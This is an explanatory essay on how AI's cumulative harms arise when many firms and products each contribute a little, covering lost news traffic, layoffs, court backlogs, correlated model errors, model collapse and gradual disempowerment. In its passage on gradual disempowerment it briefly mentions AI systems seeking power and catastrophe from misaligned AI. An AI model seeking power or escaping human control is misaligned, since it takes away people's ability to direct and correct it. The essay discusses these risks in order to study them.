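# Governing the cumulative societal harms of AI used by many actors

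## What a cumulative harm is, and why one company's promises cannot cover it

A cumulative harm of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the combined effect of many uses of AI, each of which may be small or acceptable alone. Suspected cases include a shrinking supply of entry-level jobs and a loss of the readers and income on which news and reference sites depend. Suppose a rule applies to any AI product that removes more than 1% of visits to news sites, perhaps because people read the product's summary and never click through. If thirty products each remove 0.8% of the visits left by the products before them, the rule applies to none of them, but together they remove about 21% of visits (1 − 0.992^30).

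Even a tighter limit on each product controls the total only if someone also knows, or controls, how many products there are. To hold the total to 5%, the rule would have to stop each of the thirty products at about 0.17%, or at half that if there were sixty.

Company safety commitments, the promises a company makes about its own models or products, have the same weakness. All thirty companies could promise to stay under 1% and keep that promise, and the news sites could still lose a fifth of their visits. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the general point that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, "does not generally compose", so well-behaved systems can still add up to a bad result. He also warns that a bad outcome does not by itself prove that any system misbehaved. By the same logic, a fall in visits would not prove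 that any company had broken its promise.

### Why nobody in the chain limits the total

Developers build AI models. EU law calls them providers, a term that also covers those who offer AI systems and online services. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work or services, such as a bank that answers its customers with a chatbot. Users are the people who interact with the system directly. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes companies that modify and deploy AI agents as a major and neglected class of actors that is hard to govern centrally, because turning a model into a working agent does not require a large central training run.

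None of these actors sees the total. A developer can count what people do with its own model, but not with the other twenty-nine. A news site sees its visits fall, but often cannot tell which product caused the drop or whether readers just lost interest. The reader knows only about the one link she didn't click.

This matters for law as well as for good intentions. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A tax or a liability rule can internalise it by making the person who caused the cost bear it, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the difficulty of tracing diffuse effects as one reason why AI firms keep large private gains while other people carry part of the cost. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*,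 a classification of large-scale AI risks, compare the problem to traces of lead in food. Diners cannot taste the lead in any one meal, but the damage builds up, and a regulator protects them by testing food. They conclude that audits of individual companies will not be enough, and that some institution will have to watch how the systems interact.

Better information would not prevent these harms, because companies would still have incentives to contribute to them. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, blames competitive pressure and says companies building AI are unlikely to bear the harm to society themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, examine the problem in a theoretical model where every firm foresees the consequences exactly. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to hand to AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces revenue equally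 for all firms in the sector.

Say a task costs $1 in wages if a worker does it and 30 cents if AI does, so automating it saves 70 cents. In the model's illustrative case, workers spend half their income in the sector and replace 30% of the pay they lose. Each automated task then removes 35 cents of demand from the sector, which is half of the 70 cents in pay that workers don't replace (0.5 × 0.7 × $1). If the sector has ten firms, the one that automates bears only 3.5 cents of that loss. Before the cost of fitting AI into the work, that firm gains 66.5 cents, while the ten firms together gain 35 cents.

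Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost demand per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* a measure of how quickly each further task gets harder to automate. Except at the extremes of no automation and full automation, a firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The firms would do best jointly if each automated a share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms and is zero when there is only one. This is a collective-action problem. All the firms would do better if they all held back, but a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so each would still profit by breaking an agreement to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself.

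In practice, the size of the effect depends heavily on how quickly people find other income. If they replaced all the income they lost, *ℓ* would be zero and the gap would close.

Users face a smaller version of the same problem. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another theoretical work, treats a population's ability to check what AI produces as a public good, one that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to supply it. A person who lets AI do her thinking considers the skill she may lose, but has no reason to consider the small loss to everyone else, who relied on people like her to catch mistakes.

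A single company also has little power over the total harm. If one of the thirty companies withdrew its product, the loss of visits would fall only from 21.4% to 20.8%, and probably by less, since its users would move to the other twenty-nine. Some developers say much the same about themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic explains that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, and that the company cannot commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. The policy does not address lost jobs or lost readers, but the same reasoning applies to them too.

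The argument weakens as the number of actors falls. A single company behind all thirty products could see the total, and its board could decide to limit it, though it is less clear that the company would want to. In the layoff model, a monopolist limits layoffs because the lost demand is its own, whereas lost visits hurt publishers and do not reduce the AI company's revenue, at least at first.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

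So far, "harm" has meant little more than a number going down. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines it more carefully as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes types of harm by whose interest is set back. Her example is a biased facial-recognition system. When the system leads to discrimination against a particular person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, here the people of colour whom the system scans, who may be strangers to each other. Societal harm is a setback to an interest held by society at large, here the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. People of any colour share that interest, even if the system never scans them.

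Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice. It also involves what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which she finds at three levels. Components from different makers interact inside one system, several people inside one organisation contribute to one decision, and organisations form networks in which the harm may have no single cause.

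Cumulative and societal harm therefore often occur together, but "cumulative" describes how a harm arises and "societal" describes whose interests suffer. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies might make any other explanation harder to consider. They offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system. If it did happen, it would be a cumulative harm to one person. A societal harm can also come from a single act. One user could release a forged recording the night before an election and set back everybody's interest in a fair vote.

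The thirty products are a mixed case. Each publisher's loss is its own, and the sum of those losses is at most a collective harm. It may not be even that, because a harm must be "wrongful" under Smuha's definition, and on the usual view of competition, a publisher that loses readers to a better product has lost money but has not been wronged. The societal interest is a stronger ground for concern. If so much reporting disappears that the public can no longer find out what its government is doing, people who never read the vanished papers are worse off too. Whether the loss of visits goes that far needs to be measured.

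### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk long divided it into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, and an accident as a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one agent who could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective for cases where the risk would stay about the same even if one agent changed its behaviour. They compare it to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche. Their examples include labour displacement.

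The idea has since appeared in developers' own plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind approaches severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across most kinds of mental work. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would have prevented. It leaves these risks out of scope, on the ground that they are much harder for a developer to address and often need new norms or institutions. Leaving them out is reasonable, provided someone else addresses them.

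Most cumulative harms are structural in this sense, but some structural risks involve too few actors to be cumulative. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for example, discuss a state that fears AI will let a rival find its hidden nuclear missiles, and so feels pressure to escalate first. A cumulative harm can involve misuse or accidents. Thousands of petty frauds with cloned voices, each a crime, could together make people distrust phone calls. Cumulative harms can also happen quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell cite as a case of diffused responsibility, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.

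*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that a category of risks with "especially important" structural causes would have vague boundaries. A regulator can probably do without the category and ask the narrower question of whether most of the harm would remain if any one contributor stopped.

### Is societal harm more than a sum?

Smuha describes the societal interest as going "over and above the sum of individual interests". A sceptic will ask what is left once everyone's interests are added up, since even the interest in living among equals is one that particular people have. Critch and Russell lean towards treating societal harm as a sum of individual harms, since they count harm to individuals as societal in scale once it is widespread enough. Even a sympathetic reader, Jun-E Tan (2023), wrote on a London School of Economics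 blog that the difference between collective and societal harm "begs for further clarification".

Tan herself suggests looking at the relations between people. If we picture a society as people (dots) joined by relations (lines), individual harm affects one dot, collective harm affects many, and societal harm damages the lines, including those between people whom AI has not directly harmed. In one of her examples, political advertising about climate change in Europe reached younger users far more than older ones, which presumably left the two groups with different pictures of the world. Her approach is useful in practice because researchers can survey trust between groups. It doesn't fully answer the sceptic, who can reply that a damaged relation is bad only because the people in it are worse off.

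It is better to grant the sceptic that every harm ultimately falls on individual people. A complete sum must then include people who never encountered the system, and losses too small or indirect for them to notice. *Cognitive Debt* considers only individuals, yet still finds a gap between what a person's skill is worth to her and what it is worth to everyone together. Adding up complaints, lawsuits or the losses of identifiable victims would not reveal that gap. This is enough for a working definition of societal harm as a setback to an interest that society holds in common, such as the rule of law, beyond the sum of injuries to individuals that anyone could list.

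### Should the benefits count against the harm?

The summaries that reduce visits to news sites by a fifth also save readers time. Smuha explicitly sets benefits aside, which is reasonable in a paper about gaps in the law, but a regulator has to consider them. Li and colleagues note that a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm, and cite research in which people felt briefly less lonely after using AI companions. Shah and colleagues expect very large gains from AGI in education, medicine and science, and want significant evidence before anyone decides to forgo them. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

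Subtracting harms from benefits is therefore right in principle, but people do it in ways that hide the harm. A company that weighs the whole benefit of its product against its own 0.8% of lost visits will nearly always pass its own test, and if thirty companies do the same, the original problem returns. A single total for all AI use can also mislead, because it can be positive even when the last part of that use does only harm.

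The layoff model shows this rather well. Keep the earlier figures and set *k* at $1. The firms jointly do best if they automate 35% of their tasks, and at that point their owners are better off than with no AI at all. As competitors multiply, the actual rate approaches 70%. There the owners' joint gain is back to zero, because the second half of the automation has cost them exactly what the first half earned, and workers have lost income as well. Comparing 70% with no AI suggests that owners have nothing to complain of. Comparing it with 35% suggests a tax. (The model measures welfare by owners' profits and workers' incomes. Anyone who also counts what buyers gain from lower prices would find the case for restraint weaker.)

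Even a correct net figure does not show who gains and who loses. The time a reader saves with a news summary does not pay a reporter, for example, and the summary is worth little once nobody reports the news. Irreversible losses also deserve extra caution, and Kolt would give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis. It is sensible to record harms and benefits separately, note who bears or enjoys each, and compare them both in total and for the particular step that a regulator could prevent.

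Several steps have to come before that comparison. Someone first has to add up the separate effects, since no company's own figures contain the total, and then map the harms that might follow, because there are too many to monitor them all. The next step is to measure the harms against a baseline, ideally an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A regulator needs those results to see which harms existing commitments and laws leave uncovered, and to choose instruments that address them.

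## Working out how separate effects add up

Adding up the effects of the thirty products works for lost visits, but separate effects can combine in other ways. A regulator who uses the wrong method may misjudge both the size of a harm and what would reduce it. It helps to distinguish five ways effects combine: simple addition, capacity thresholds, correlated error, feedback and competitive pressure. One harm can involve several of them.

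### Simple addition

If a company's harm is the number of its uses of AI, *n*, times the harm per use, *h*, the total across companies is *n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂ + …. Carbon emissions add up this way. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI risks to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor and the damage comes from all of them together. Lost visits are also nearly additive. Adding the losses from the thirty products gives 24%, slightly more than the true figure of about 21%, because the products all draw on the same shrinking pool of readers.

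When harms simply add up, removing one contributor lowers the total by about that contributor's share, whoever else is active. A tonne of carbon from a small firm does as much damage as a tonne from a large one, so the natural policy is a uniform charge per unit of harm, or a cap on the total.

Cleaner products alone may not be enough. If the harm per use halves while use triples, the total rises by half. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level, despite better efficiency and more renewable power. (The figure covers the whole company, so AI accounts for only part of it.)

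### Capacity thresholds

Suppose a court can process 1,000 filings a month and receives 950. A hundred firms then start drafting legal claims with AI, and each files one extra claim a month. The court now receives 1,050 filings a month, so its backlog grows by 50 a month. Whenever monthly arrivals, *A*, exceed monthly capacity, *C*, the backlog grows by *A* − *C* a month.

The court could have absorbed fifty extra filings a month without harm. The next fifty cause all the harm, but nothing distinguishes the firms that sent them from the firms that sent the first fifty. Each firm can truthfully say that the court would have coped if its filing had been the only extra one. If one firm stops, the backlog still grows by 49 filings a month, and the growth ends only when fifty firms stop, whichever fifty they are.

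The backlog would also outlast the extra claims that caused it. After a year, 600 filings are waiting. Even if all hundred firms then stopped filing extra claims, the court could clear only 50 old filings a month and would need another year to finish them.

Real filings arrive unevenly, so delays grow before the court reaches capacity. In the simplest queueing model with random arrivals, the average filing takes 1/(*C* − *A*) months from arrival to decision. That is about 15 hours at 950 filings a month, three days at 990 and a month at 999. A sharp rise in delay after a small rise in demand is therefore good evidence that an institution is near its limit.

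A uniform charge works poorly here because the same filing does almost no harm when the court is quiet and a great deal when it is full. The regulator needs to know how much spare capacity the court has left, then add more or slow filings before it runs out. For instance, the court could decide in advance to call in extra judges whenever filings pass 970 a month.

### Correlated error

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her with probability 0.2^10, about one in ten million. If they share one model that gives the same answer every time, the probability is 0.2. In both cases she can expect two wrongful rejections from ten applications, and an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 20% error rate at each. Only an auditor who tracked the same applicants across employers would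 see that joint rejections are far more common under the shared model than they would be if the errors were independent.

Monoculture is when many actors rely on the same or similar models. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the effects of wide deployment that nobody can predict by examining a single model. Shared models in finance and shared pricing software raise the same concern.

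The obvious remedy is to use a variety of models. If the ten employers divided themselves among *k* independent models, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would be 0.2^*k*, which is 4% with two models and 0.8% with three. A second review by a person or a different method would help in the same way. These figures assume that different models make different mistakes.

The theory began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which modelled firms that can rank candidates with a shared algorithm or with their own, less accurate, human evaluators. Each firm may do best to choose the algorithm, but even without a dramatic failure, the firms together may hire worse people than if they had all relied on humans. This is because a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrates is underrated at every firm that uses it, while separate evaluators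 give her several chances to be noticed.

Later theory suggests that the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if, instead of simply following the ranking, they account for rivals pursuing the same top-ranked applicants.

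Whether separate systems fail together has to be tested. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a base model, will produce more uniform outcomes. In the paper's tests, sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how developers adapted them.

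Language models from different companies also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

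Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The 60% and the 87% come from different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Some agreement may also come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can attract people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at *r*, averaging them helps as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n*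 − 1)*r*) independent ones. By that formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

The best evidence from actual decisions concerns older technology. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and models built for each client compared their play with that of the client's current employees. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier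 experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, and found that the pattern of rejections very closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

That comparison is suggestive, but the two datasets differ in more than the use of algorithms. Most pymetrics applicants applied only once, so those who applied ten times are an unusual group. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model if they had applied to every position.

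Philosophers and economists dispute how much this matters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. With three candidates and two vacancies, one person goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, and if the rankings are random, each candidate's risk is one in three either way. A shared algorithm might exclude a particular group more often or less often, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that language models share biases that lead to unequal rates of exclusion.

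Kim and colleagues simulated hiring and found that employers' use of the same or similar models can both hurt and help applicants. When twenty employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. But when each employer had one job to fill, applicants who were hired got employers they liked better if all the employers used the same model. Employers did best with the latest models from several companies, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. A rule that forced employers to use worse models for the sake of variety could therefore backfire.

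The argument that the number of jobs is fixed works well for hiring but poorly elsewhere, because if ten banks use the same model and all wrongly refuse a loan, or ten clinics all miss the same tumour, nobody else need gain. Hedden and Raghavan do accept a different objection, that a single algorithm wastes information that several would have supplied. They suggest that combining many algorithms into one could recover this information, but doubt that doing so is practical. The Colombian result gives some reason for that doubt, at least when the algorithms are combined by a simple vote.

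### Feedback

An effect can also cause more of itself. If each round produces a further round *g* times as large, an initial effect of 1 grows to a total of 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is between 0 and 1, and grows without limit when *g* is 1 or more. The total is twice the original effect when *g* is 0.5 and ten times when *g* is 0.9. A negative *g* means that the system counteracts the effect, and a value of −0.5 reduces it by a third.

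Harm that keeps growing after its original cause has stopped is a sign of feedback. The best policy is usually to break the loop early, because a small change in *g* has a large effect when *g* is close to 1. Schön and colleagues discuss one loop in AI's environmental effects, the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it.

The most studied example is "model collapse", in which models get worse when trained on the output of earlier models. It would be a cumulative harm because text that one company's product adds to the web can end up in every other company's training data. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Quality fell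 with each generation. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

When each generation learns from a sample of the one before, rare things disappear first. Suppose one fact in a thousand concerns an obscure village, and each generation learns from 100 facts sampled from the previous one. The chance that the sample omits the village is 0.999^100, or about 90%, and if it does, later generations can't recover the missing facts. The spread of the data also shrinks. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 points drawn from the previous one's curve, using the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, about 37% of it remains.

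The experiment's main condition was severe, since each generation discarded all the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it, the decline was minor. In their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged this condition, arguing that new text on the web is added to old text and does not replace it. In a simple regression model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Keeping all the data, human and synthetic, held the error below about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of a single generation. Experiments with language, image and molecule models also showed no runaway decline when the data was kept.

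Newer results fall between the two. Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They use "collapse" to mean that improvement stops, whereas Shumailov and colleagues meant that performance declines. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues let all the data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of it, as a developer with a limited training budget might. Performance worsened slowly and did not crash.

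Leading models have kept improving as AI-written text has spread online, so a general collapse in model quality looks unlikely while developers keep human data and filter what they add. A loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out, because average scores could hide it. Both risks are reasons to preserve dated collections of human writing and record where new text comes from.

### Competitive pressure

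The total harm can keep growing even when everyone can see it, as in the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. This happens whenever a firm gains more from an action than its own share of the cost, but less than the cost to the whole group. It can also happen in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of a hiring market, where each firm may do best by adopting an algorithm even though, if every firm does so, they all end up with weaker staff.

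Firms in such a trap continue even after they learn about the harm, and may say that they would stop if their rivals had to stop too. The right policy is a charge or limit that applies to every firm at once, which the firms have a reason to support. They have no such reason when the harm falls on outsiders, such as news publishers, so industry support is a poor test of whether a rule is needed.

Competition often drives the other forms too. It can push firms to file more claims than a court can handle or to buy the same leading model as everyone else.

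### When sectors affect one another

Kasirzadeh extends this reasoning from single markets to whole societies, contrasting a "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

In her accumulative pathway, different AI systems first cause local damage, for instance to jobs, security or trust in information. The damage spreads along particular connections between the economy, politics and the military, and separate disruptions then strengthen each other. Institutions become worse at correcting problems, so each new shock is more likely to add to the instability, until even a modest one may be enough.

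Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have already left the world fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario is a thought experiment and does not estimate how likely these events are. It also illustrates the theory awkwardly, because simultaneous attacks on three continents' power grids are not a modest shock and would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

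She answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but economies recovered, so it is little evidence of irreversible collapse. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor them, through bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. That is sensible advice, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and for now nobody can test whether a society is approaching one.

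Kulveit et al. (2025) describe a different outcome, "gradual disempowerment", in which society keeps running but people lose their influence over it. Their argument has six steps.

1. Governments, markets and cultures broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions in line on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the institutions depend on human work and thought.
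3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Influence in one area protects influence in others, so losses spread. Economic power, for example, can buy changes in the law that bring more economic power.
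6. If all these institutions drift together, people may become permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

Competition alone is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power, if companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose. He argues that even if wages vanished, owners of capital would still receive income, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. People with money would still decide which films, books and ideas find a market. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have good advice, strong reasons to keep control and few others to coordinate with. He expects power to concentrate in a few hands unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses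 that disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxation both depend on a state that continues to enforce them, and that culture shapes what consumers want. They add that a person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than she directs it, as modern monarchs do. These replies make total disempowerment easier to imagine but don't show that it is likely. The disagreement matters less to a regulator than it seems to, because on either view a society is gravely harmed when most people lose their economic and political influence to a small elite.

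### Whether societies notice and correct

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without reacting. He expects workers to organise, political movements to form and countries to take different paths. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He adds that the European Union, with its stronger tradition of labour protection, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

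The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and expects self-correction to weaken over time rather than be absent from the start. But it does show that both arguments rest on an undefended assumption that the forces of correction will be outweighed. Nobody has measured whether *g* in the earlier formula is positive or negative for society as a whole.

Jedlička's history shows more clearly that people resisted harms than that they corrected them. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Public alarm can also cause damage, as when customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and bring it down by withdrawing their money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that aviation, medicine and finance all learned to manage their hazards, but warns that institutions can improve and still fall behind the demands on them.

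Timing therefore matters as much as willingness. Davidson argues that a gradual harm gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, more effectively than they could today. This argument is persuasive for the court, whose clerks can count the backlog every month. If they took eighteen months to act, 900 filings would be waiting, which is bad but repairable. The argument is less persuasive for ten employers with the same faulty model, since none of them sees the others' rejections. It is weakest where the harm weakens people's ability to notice it, for example by reducing local reporting or making people less able to check what AI tells them, because the public may then learn of the loss only once it is hard to repair.

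## Mapping the harms and choosing which to monitor

To map a cumulative harm, a regulator should start from whatever might suffer and work back to the causes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the interest to protect and the people who hold it.
2. List the actors and uses of AI that affect it, including those with only a small effect.
3. Draw the causal pathway from those uses to the harm, one link at a time.
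4. Record what else affects the interest, such as a recession.
5. Rank the harm against others by its severity, how hard it would be to reverse and how good the evidence is.

AI summaries might reduce visits to the news sites, which could then lead to less advertising income, then fewer reporters, then less scrutiny of local government. Any of these steps might not happen. For example, if the sites replaced the lost advertising with subscriptions, they could lose a fifth of their visits and keep all their reporters. Mapping the steps separately lets a regulator check each one, which is easier than settling whether AI is bad for journalism.

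Existing lists of risks, surveys of experts and databases of incidents all contain useful material for mapping cumulative harms, though each leaves out something the map needs.

### Lists of risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a database that held 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks by its 2026 edition. The database sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as loss of privacy or declining job quality. It also classifies their causes by whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The database is a good way to check a list of harms for omissions, because the average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains.

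The AI Risk Repository is less helpful on cumulative harm. Its causal categories have no place for harm to which many actors each contribute a little. Slattery and colleagues also left some entries unclassified because they were too broad, and their example, "damage to political and economic institutions", is a clear case of societal harm. They acknowledge that the database does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks.

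In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) drew 13 categories and 50 sources of systemic risk from 86 academic documents. They use "systemic risk" in the sense of the EU's AI Act, which covers large-scale effects of the most capable general-purpose models on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, among other things. They concluded that such risks are usually cumulative and look more like climate change than like sudden events. They did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

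The two lists are also not linked to each other. "Ability to automate jobs" is a source and "economy" is a risk, but a regulator who wants to monitor the connection needs to know whether automation first reduces hiring, hours or pay. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticizes discussion of AI risk in general for the same gap and proposes tracing each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass death.

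That scheme suits sudden harms best, although a gradual fall in hiring would also qualify, because Chin's definition of an event includes a change in circumstances. For slow harms, Schön and colleagues' framework for AI's environmental effects is easier to use. It begins with background conditions, such as weak regulation and a few dominant companies, then adds the mechanisms that amplify damage, and ends with observable effects, such as depleted resources.

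Lists can also mislead about which risks are most serious. Risks from interacting AI systems appear in only 7% of the frameworks in the repository, but this figure measures how often people have written about them, not how serious they are. Similarly, a risk left out of a short official list may still be serious. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, specifies four risks, and job loss is not one of them.

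### Asking experts

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's anonymized answers and reasons, and can revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

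The experts assessed the repository's 24 subdomains, rating severity only for those they knew well. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. They rated each subdomain twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then assuming that both took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

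If nothing changed, the experts expected the five most severe risks to be dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores ranged from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, so the order means very little. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five stayed above 10%, including two that would mostly develop slowly: environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

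The panel judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Adding these percentages together would count some disasters twice. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) and "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%). "Competitive dynamics" is more a cause of other harms than a harm itself. Saeri and colleagues warn that the study did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated.

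The severity scale also has problems. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the threshold for catastrophe, even in a future where society as a whole was flourishing. The scale counts gross losses without subtracting anyone's gains. It also puts a year of unemployment for a million well-paid people at the same severity level as a million deaths.

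Some of the experts on the panel nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America, while 17 people came from Asia and two from Africa. Many of the call centres that serve American and British customers are in India and the Philippines, so the panel probably included few people who would see those jobs disappear.

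Several rounds of discussion can correct a mistake that some of the experts notice, but not one they all share. Saeri and colleagues suspect the experts share one such bias, because the severity scale may make security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns but 20th on the severity scale, so the scale may be missing part of what worries them. A regulator could use the results to check its shortlist, and should ask call-centre staff, publishers and court clerks what they would add.

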